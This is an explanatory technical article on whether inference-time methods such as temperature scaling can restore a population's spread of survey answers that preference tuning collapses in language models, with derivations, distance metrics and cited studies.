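# Can inference-time calibration replace training for distributional alignment?

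## What does it mean for a model's answers to match a population?

A large language model generates text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. Researchers increasingly use such models as stand-ins for people, for example to pilot a questionnaire or forecast how a state will vote on a ballot measure. These uses require the model to give each answer as often as people do, so a single sensible answer is of little use. Distributional alignment is how closely a model's distribution over answers matches a population distribution, which is the share of a stated group of people who would give each possible answer to a question.

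Suppose a population splits 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent across a survey question's four answers, A to D. A model puts 99 percent of its probability on A and divides the last 1 percent evenly among the rest. If the question were graded like an exam, with the most popular answer counted as correct, the model would do very well. But it represents the population poorly, because 45 percent of people chose an answer other than A and the model gives those answers a combined probability of only 1 percent.

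Developers build chatbots by starting from a base model, trained only to predict text, and then applying preference tuning, which is further training towards outputs that human raters prefer. The tuned model tends to concentrate on a few answers even where people are divided. Developers can train it again with a different objective, or they can leave the model alone and change how they draw answers from it. The second option takes less computation, but how much of the population's spread of answers it can restore is an open question.

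*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer in the same proportion as the population does. The paper also describes two kinds of pluralism that don't require matching percentages. In Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable view, and in steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts one requested perspective.

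### Reading a distribution out of a model

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a logit, a raw score $z$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after a temperature $T$ has divided them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. Applying temperature $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example, the odds of A against any other single answer are 297 to 1. At $T = 2$ they fall to the square root of that, about 17 to 1, and the probability of A drops from 0.99 to 0.85. Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the order of the answers never changes. A model that ranks them wrongly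 will therefore do so at every temperature.

The most direct way to get a model's distribution is to read its token probabilities. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, pose a multiple-choice question, take the next-token probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to sum to one. They handle refusals separately. This method takes one call per question, but it has three problems. Many providers return only the few most likely tokens, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes, so the probability of an unlikely answer may be missing. The first token may also disagree with the answer the model goes on to write. Finally, an option's position in the list can affect the result, which is why Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, chose to collect free-text answers and have a second model sort them into the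 survey's categories.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each sampled conversation as comparable to one respondent. Small samples often miss minority answers. According to *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), an answer with 10 percent probability has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1, five samples would still miss it 59 percent of the time by chance. The lower temperature accounts for the rest, because it reduces the answer's probability from 10 percent to about 4 percent if a single other answer holds the remaining 90 percent.

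Researchers can also ask the model to state the percentages directly, for instance "A: 50%, B: 25%, C: 15%, D: 10%", and use those as its distribution. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call this second-order prediction and argue that it is better suited in principle to matching a population. The best strategy for guessing a single toss of a biased coin is always to name the more likely side, which doesn't reveal how biased the coin is. Asking for the bias itself rewards reporting it correctly.

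These read-outs can give very different pictures of the same model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 calls asking Llama-3.3-70B to name one travel destination produced only 2 different destinations, while a single call asking for a distribution produced 35. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate, but *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that stated distributions are often more accurate than sampled answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the read-outs as interchangeable. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, uses token probabilities for base models and stated distributions for tuned ones, because each works best that way. This is a fair way to compare their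 best performance, but any gap between base and tuned models then mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the read-out.

### Measuring the distance

Entropy measures spread:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the example, the population's answers have an entropy of 1.68 bits and the model's have about 0.10. An even split over four answers has the maximum entropy, 2 bits. Entropy is calculated from one distribution alone, so it doesn't show whether the model spreads its probability over the answers people give.

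For that one needs a distance between two distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

*Beyond Facts* (2026) describes total variation distance as the least probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model in the example puts 0.44 too much probability on A and 0.44 too little on the other answers combined, so its total variation distance is 0.44. A uniform model, with 25 percent on each answer, would differ from the population by 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so its distance would be half their sum, or 0.30.

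A model that ignores the question therefore comes closer to the population than one that correctly identifies the majority view, though it is still badly wrong. A model could also have exactly the population's entropy and be farther from it than either of these. If the true shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent and the model reverses them to 10, 15, 20 and 55 percent, the distance is 0.50.

On real surveys too, the uniform answer can be closer to the population than a model's answers are. On 59 economics questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, Grief-Albert and colleagues found an average total variation of 0.271 for the uniform answer. Three preference-tuned models, sampled as simulated respondents at a temperature of 1.5, scored between 0.37 and 0.46. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) defines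 distributional alignment as average total variation and, on its own questions, reports 0.363 for the uniform answer and about 0.71 for putting all the probability on the true majority answer. Any method that only flattens a collapsed model's answers will therefore improve the score at first, so a method should at least beat the uniform answer.

Two other distances are common. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

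$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite even when the model assigns zero probability to an answer. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and papers do not always make clear which of the two they report.

Wasserstein distance is for answers that have an order. Suppose everyone surveyed picks "a great deal". A model that always picks "a fair amount" and a model that always picks "not at all" both have a total variation of 1, although the first is plainly nearer. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason: it counts how far along the scale the probability has to travel. With $F(k)$ for the share of answers at or below step $k$, the formula in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a sum of gaps between cumulative shares:

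$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_k |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the number of answers minus one puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sensibly uses Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for questions with unordered ones. If A to D are steps on a scale, the example gives the following results.

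| Shares of A, B, C, D (%) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population: 55, 20, 15, 10 | 1.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed: 99, then 0.33 each | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Uniform: 25 each | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Reversed: 10, 15, 20, 55 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The collapsed model and the uniform answer score nearly the same on Wasserstein distance, because the uniform answer puts a quarter of its probability at the far end of the scale, which few people chose. The choice of metric can change how methods rank.

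A small distance can also come from sampling error alone. Meister and colleagues had models write out sequences of 30 answers, and calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Surveys have sampling error too. A random poll of 1,000 people from the population in the example would typically differ from the true shares by about 0.02.

### Which population, and which distribution?

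Most of the evidence comes from two collections of survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answer shares for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. One question is about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. The shares are 53.8, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percent, from "a top priority" down to "should not be done", so the invented split above is not unusual. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with answer shares by country. Its similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

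Such shares are easy to confuse with two other quantities involved in a model's training. One is how often an answer occurs in text. Base models learn this, but it is a biased guide to what people think. People write about what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend, for example, cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), how often an event appears in text also does not reliably predict how often it happens. Some groups write far more than others. A well-run survey corrects for this by choosing whom to ask and weighting the replies, but nobody makes these corrections for the internet.

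The other quantity is how often raters prefer an answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes preference data as typically consisting of prompts, pairs of candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Two raters who disagree about education spending can both prefer the same well-written response, and the label will not show that they disagree. The label also may not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

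Hiring more representative raters might not solve this. The raters behind the model that Durmus and colleagues tested were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. This is one question and one model, whose training also used a written set of principles, but it shows that a model's answers can differ greatly from a population's even when its raters roughly match that population's demographics.

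### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, a model is usually called "calibrated" when its confidence matches its factual accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. When Sorensen and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as well calibrated to a population, they mean instead that it gives each answer as often as the population does.

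Calibrating a model to a population can conflict with calibrating it to the evidence. In Wagner and Abend's example, based on a survey of American adults, 80 percent say the Earth is round, 10 percent say it is flat and 10 percent are unsure. A model calibrated to that population would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, which a model calibrated to the evidence would almost never do.

On opinion questions, by contrast, benchmarks often take the majority's answer as the correct one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) shows that a classifier that reproduces human shares perfectly can then fail the standard calibration test. In the opening example, such a classifier would give A 55 percent confidence. Because A always counts as correct, the test would find the classifier underconfident by 45 points. To pass, it would have to raise A towards 100 percent, as the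 collapsed model does.

Population shares are not the right target for every use. Wagner and Abend object that a model that samples its views in proportion gives each user a single view at full confidence, so the variety appears only across many responses. Sorensen and colleagues concede that proportional matching repeats common opinions even when they are harmful, and Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe rather than a score to maximize. These are good reasons not to want a medical chatbot to match population shares, but they matter much less when the task is to simulate an opinion poll.

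### What counts as inference-time

An inference-time method changes how a trained model is used without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. It may alter the prompt, the temperature, or the answer probabilities after the model has computed them, or it may pool the output of several models. Some of these methods still need survey data. Jo fits one temperature to a set of training questions and applies it to all the others, and separately fits a temperature to each question. Both are inference-time methods because they change only a number outside the model. The single temperature needs survey results only for the training questions, but fitting a temperature to each question requires knowing the share of people who gave each answer to that question. Anyone who has those shares has little use for a simulated answer, so the question-by-question version is best read as an upper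 limit on what temperature can do.

Adjusting a model's outputs has another limit, which more survey data cannot remove. Wu and Bodhwani observe that calibration can move probability among the answers already represented but cannot add a missing one.

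## Why does preference tuning narrow a model's answers?

An inference-time method has to work with the distribution that training produces, so it matters how training narrows that distribution. Part of the narrowing follows mathematically from the standard objective for preference tuning, which turns a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model even when training works as intended.

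### From a majority of raters to near-certainty

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for the two usual methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, raters compare pairs of responses, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response a score $r$, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. DPO skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

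Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters prefers A. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which $p$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} \quad\text{so}\quad r_A-r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score gap is 0 for an even split, 0.41 for a 60–40 split and 1.39 for an 80–20 split. At this stage, the raters' exact shares can still be calculated from the scores.

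The next step is where the minority disappears. Developers train the model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which tuning starts:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from B to A cannot improve the total, so the two answers must be worth the same once the penalty is counted:

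$$r_A - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} = r_B - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Rearranging this and putting in the reward gap gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. In their example, 80 percent of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the tuned model gives A a probability of 99.9999 percent.

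In a milder hypothetical case, 40 percent of a population holds A and 60 percent holds B. The reference model gives A 30 percent, so its total variation distance from the population is 0.10. Among the raters, 60 percent prefer the response that gives A, perhaps because it is better written. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1. Multiplying by the reference odds of 3 to 7 gives about 25 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 96 percent. Its distance from the population is now 0.56.

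Choosing raters who shared the population's views would not have solved the problem. If 40 percent of them had preferred A, the tuned model would have given A a probability of 0.7 percent. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a 51–49 split in A's favor is enough to raise its probability from 30 percent to 96 percent.

The same is true of questions with more answers, provided that one score per answer can describe the raters' choices. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its probability under the reference model times $p_{\text{best}}^{1/\beta}$, where $p_{\text{best}}$ is the share of raters who like that answer best. If those shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the tuned model gives the most popular answer a probability of more than 99.99 percent.

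These figures describe the optimum of the objective, and training may stop well short of it. Raters also seldom compare bare survey answers, so a tuned model's behaviour on a survey depends on how the rewards learned from other comparisons generalise to surveys. Still, Slocum and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was more overconfident on factual multiple-choice tests after DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. That fits the prediction, although factual questions, unlike opinion questions, have a right answer.

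Sharpening can help when raters disagree only by mistake, because amplifying the majority then cancels out errors, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues concede this for HH-RLHF, a preference dataset on which they trained models, where raters disagree 37 percent of the time and much of that disagreement is probably noise. But the formula also amplifies the majority on opinion questions, where a simulation has to reproduce the disagreement.

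*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same formula. It splits the penalty into two parts, one of which rewards entropy, and proves that the optimum leaves every answer some probability as long as the reference model does. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the usual name for a model's concentration on a few outputs. The proof is sound, but "some probability" can be very little. In the 80–20 case B keeps about one chance in a million, so a simulated poll of 1,000 people would almost never include it. (Soft Preference Learning, the alternative objective that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two parts of the penalty separate weights.)

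### Rival explanations

A split among raters is only one possible source of sharpening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour typical text, because people find familiar wording easier to process and more believable. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real merit, the base model's probability stands in for typicality, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which drops out.) With this reward the optimum becomes

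$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the reference distribution itself. To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another. A perfect reward model would reproduce this bias, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that it would persist however much preference data developers collected.

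In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective's optimal distribution is already narrow, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A better training algorithm would only reach that narrow distribution more reliably. Slocum and colleagues' result is a special case in which the split among raters sets the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues also observe that when two answers earn the same reward, tuning leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model, so changing $\beta$ does not raise the rarer answer's odds against the other.

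Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, regard the KL penalty as merely a brake. They blame the practice of maximizing average reward, in which each answer counts in proportion to how often the model already gives it. For the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ over the course of training, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

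where $p_i$ is the model's current probability for answer $i$, and $a_i$ is that answer's reward minus the current average reward. If two answers are tied for best, the likelier one gets the larger update, which makes it likelier still. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, but their own equation doesn't support quite that much. If every possible answer earns the same reward, every $a$ is zero and the odds stay put. Two tied answers drift apart only while some worse answer still holds part of the probability, and the drift slows as that answer dies out.

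The explanations predict different outcomes when raters are evenly split on the content. In the invented case, where the reference model gives A 30 percent, GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis predicts that A stays at 30 percent. If raters preferred typical text, the model would shift towards B, the reference model's most likely answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, A would fall to about 0.3 percent, though this figure is only illustrative because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from per-token averages over whole responses. Training on average reward without a penalty would also shift the model towards B, but only gradually and only if a worse answer was available. Several of these mechanisms could easily operate in one model.

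### Which training stage does the narrowing?

These explanations all start from a reward, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that much of the loss can happen before training uses any reward. They studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the intermediate version from every training stage. The 13 models have about 7 billion parameters each and include one base model and three lines trained from it. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The six RL-Zero models skip the first two stages.

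Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested topics. They mainly measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between outputs for the same prompt, computed with a sentence-embedding model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

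| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, preference tuning in the strict sense removed almost none of the variety in the model's answers. The big drop in variety came when the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. The Instruct line drew on more sources and lost less variety at that stage. Jang and colleagues likewise trace the failures of repeated sampling to instruction-focused training.

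DPO can narrow a model's answers. In the Instruct line, which still had some spread, it reduced diversity by 23 points. By the time the Think model reached DPO, its preferred and rejected examples were probably both close to what it already produced, so DPO had little diversity left to remove. The two lines are not cleanly comparable, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think model. That stage recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, and some of that recovery may come from retraining itself.

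The RL-Zero result is evidence against average-reward maximization as the main cause of narrowing in these models. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty to limit collapse, yet RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. But some of that diversity was mistakes. RL-Zero models solved only 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, against 93 percent for Think. On the same problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's, as Sinha and colleagues would expect.

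None of the 15 tasks compares a model's answers with survey shares, and Karouzos and colleagues say that they cannot tell which perspectives disappear. For example, on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think model lost 78 percent of its diversity by the embedding measure, but a classifier trained to detect contradictions still found them between its outputs. The outputs may express a real range of positions in similar words, or the model may be inconsistent.

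Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the Think models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and by 32 percent on geometry problems, but diversity barely changed. The largest gain in diversity was 0.046, on story writing, where the measure had fallen from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20. They infer that the loss lies in the weights, and that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". The experiment supports the first inference well but doesn't establish the second, because switching off the reasoning is only one of many things a user can change at inference time. The weights may still hold usable information about other answers even if they make one answer dominate.

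Tuned models are not always too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the target on some datasets. Flattening the distribution in those cases would move it further from the target.

### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety is harmless because tuning removes poor responses and combines the content of several good ones into one longer response. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to manage one's time better. The chat model's responses to the same question were more alike, with a word overlap of 0.36 on the controversial questions, compared with 0.17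 for the base model. They were also about 11 times as long. When a base-model response contained something the chat response lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base-model response unhelpful.

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues partly tested this by measuring diversity among only the correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. If tuning only removed errors, that diversity would not fall. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 percent of the total drop in diversity remained among correct outputs, much as Lake and colleagues would predict. The share was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

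Neither part of Lake and colleagues' explanation applies to a single-choice survey question. Quality control can properly remove a garbled reply or a letter that matches no option, but A and B are both legitimate opinions, so a model that moves A from 30 to 96 percent isn't removing errors. A one-letter answer also can't combine several views. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model shifted towards presenting both sides. Presenting both sides is often better for someone who wants to understand an issue, but a survey respondent has to pick one option. If all the simulated respondents say "both", there are no shares to compare with the population's.

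Lake and colleagues' own figures also support this. When they sampled five responses per question, the chat model's stance varied less between responses than the base model's did. They describe this as a loss of distributional pluralism offset by a gain in Overton pluralism, but say they did not study the diversity of answers to subjective survey questions.

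## When does raising the temperature bring the spread back?

Since temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$, a temperature of $1/\beta$ should cancel the exponent that preference tuning puts on the raters' odds. For two answers, the tuned model's odds become

$$\left(\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right)^{\beta} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

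The higher temperature fully restores the raters' odds. But it also flattens the reference model's odds almost completely, because they had no exponent for it to cancel.

In the earlier case, a 60–40 split among raters moved A from 30 to 96 percent at $\beta = 0.1$, although only 40 percent of the population holds A. At a temperature of 10, the raters' contribution to the odds returns to 1.5:1, but the reference model's odds on A also move from 3:7 to about 0.92:1, as if it had given A 48 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.38:1, or about 58 percent for A. The total variation distance from the population falls from 0.56 to 0.18, but the reference model's distance was only 0.10 before any tuning.

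Raising the temperature moves the probability of A toward 50 percent but never below it. The distance then approaches 0.10, the score of a coin toss. The best temperature for this question is infinite, which discards everything the model has learned about the answers.

Raising the temperature works much better if the raters share the population's views. If 40 percent of both groups prefer A, the tuned model gives A a probability of only 0.7 percent. A temperature of 10 raises that to 38 percent, and a temperature of about 12 raises it to 40. The tuned model is more lopsided here than in the first case, but raising the temperature can still recover the population's split because the model's most likely answer is also the population's most common one.

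### The order of the answers never changes

Because temperature preserves the model's ranking, the top answer out of $n$ can never fall below a share of $1/n$. Temperature also shrinks all the gaps between answers by the same factor:

$$\ln\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

where $p'$ is the probability after the change. A question with four answers has three independent gaps, and a single number has to correct all of them. An exact match is possible only if the model's log-odds are already proportional to the population's.

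Raising the temperature can bring a model close to the population even when it can't produce an exact match. In the opening example, where the population splits 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the collapsed model at a temperature of 4.4 gives A 55 percent and the other answers 15 percent each. Its distance drops from 0.44 to 0.05, far below the uniform answer's 0.30. The 20 percent and 10 percent answers still get equal shares, because the collapsed model gave them equal probabilities and changing the temperature keeps equal probabilities equal. The model with the reversed shares is farther from the population than the uniform answer is at every temperature.

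### How high does the temperature have to be?

Suppose the logits of two answers differ by $g = z_A - z_B$, and the population gives A a share $q$. At temperature $T$ the model's odds are $e^{g/T}$. Setting these equal to $q/(1-q)$ and solving gives

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\dfrac{q}{1-q}}$$

The formula gives a usable temperature only when its result is positive. If the model favors one answer and the population favors the other, the result is negative, and no temperature setting can make the model's distribution match the population's.

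Logit gaps are measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a gap of 14 nats means odds of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to 1. An 80–20 split among raters produces roughly this gap at $\beta = 0.1$. A temperature of about 16.5 turns it into a 70–30 split. The table gives the temperature for other gaps and targets.

| Target split | Gap of 2 nats (88% on A) | Gap of 5 nats (99.3%) | Gap of 14 nats (99.9999%) |
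|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 80–20 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| 70–30 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| 60–40 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| 55–45 | 10.0 | 24.9 | 69.8 |

The required temperature varies by a factor of more than 70 within this table. This is a problem for simulations, which need one temperature for the whole questionnaire when the true shares are unknown. A temperature of 16.5 is right for a 70–30 question with a gap of 14 nats. On a 70–30 question with a gap of 2 nats, the same temperature gives 53–47, which cuts the majority's lead from 40 points to 6. A high temperature also adds randomness to each answer separately, which tends to weaken the correlations between a simulated person's answers.

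### What commercial interfaces allow

Temperatures of 10 or more are far above the range that some providers accept. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* limits temperature to between 0 and 2. At 2, the tuned model in the first case above still gives A 83 percent, and odds of a million to one fall only to a thousand to one. A temperature of 2 can produce a 70–30 split only if the model initially gives its top answer no more than 84 percent.

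The limit matters less to a user who can see the token probabilities, because they can calculate the effect of any temperature afterwards. OpenAI's interface returns the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position, which is usually enough for a question with four or five answer letters. But OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not support every setting. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, but reports still getting some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that GPT-5-nano accepted only the default temperature of 1. These are individual reports, and support may have changed since.

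Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting in steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it let developers set either temperature or a related sampling parameter, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards and says it ignores any value a user sends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, and some values produce an error.

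If an interface fixes the temperature at 1 and hides the token probabilities, users can estimate the model's distribution over single answers only by sampling repeatedly. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 14 nats, the less likely one would appear about once for every 1.2 million calls. A user who never sees that answer has no estimate of its probability to rescale. On current evidence, large temperature corrections are mainly an option for models with public weights.

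### Single tokens and whole responses

The calculations so far treat an answer as a single token, such as a letter. When a model writes several words, ordinary temperature acts on each token in turn. Slocum and colleagues contrast this with a temperature that acts on the whole response. For a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the two are

$$\pi_{\text{token}}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1})^{1/T}}{Z(y_{1:i-1})} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{whole}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

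Each $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Token-level temperature uses a new $Z$ at every step, summed over only the possible next tokens. Whole-response temperature uses a single $Z$, summed over every response the model could write.

Even in a tiny example, applying temperature to each token can give a very different result from applying it to whole responses. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Only one continuation can follow X, while ten equally likely ones can follow Y, so the model can write one response with probability 0.6 and ten with probability 0.04 each. At a temperature of 2, token-level sampling weights X by $\sqrt{0.6}$ and Y by $\sqrt{0.4}$, which gives X a probability of 55 percent. Applied to whole responses, the same temperature gives X a weight of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and the ten Y responses a total weight of $10\sqrt{0.04}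 = 2$, so the probability of X falls to 28 percent.

Whole-response temperature preserves the order of complete responses, which token-level temperature doesn't, and Slocum and colleagues count this as an advantage. In the example, the response that begins with X is still the most likely single response, at 28 percent against 7 percent for each of the others. But for a survey that sorts free-text replies into categories, this can be the wrong order to preserve. If X is "no" and Y is "yes" followed by one of ten reasons, raising the temperature turns a 60 percent majority for "no" into a 72 percent majority for "yes", only because the model has more ways to phrase a yes.

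Whole-response temperature is also hard to apply at inference time, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible response. Slocum and colleagues instead build it into training, using an alternative objective whose optimum is the DPO model's distribution at a chosen whole-response temperature. If a question comes with a short list of written answers, a user with access to the model's probabilities can compute the probability of each full answer and rescale them. If the answers are single letters, whole-response temperature is the same as per-token temperature.

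### What high temperatures do to fluency

At any point in a sentence, many of the tokens in a model's vocabulary would make no sense. Each has a tiny probability, but raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. Suppose that 10,000 senseless tokens share 0.1 percent of the probability equally, and one sensible token has the rest. At a temperature of 1.4, the senseless tokens together hold 9 percent, and at 2 they hold 76 percent. Each token is another chance for an error, so a 50-token response has a 5 percent chance of containing at least one senseless token at a temperature of 1, and a 99 percent chance at 1.4. A real model has many sensible options and a less even tail, so these figures are only illustrative.

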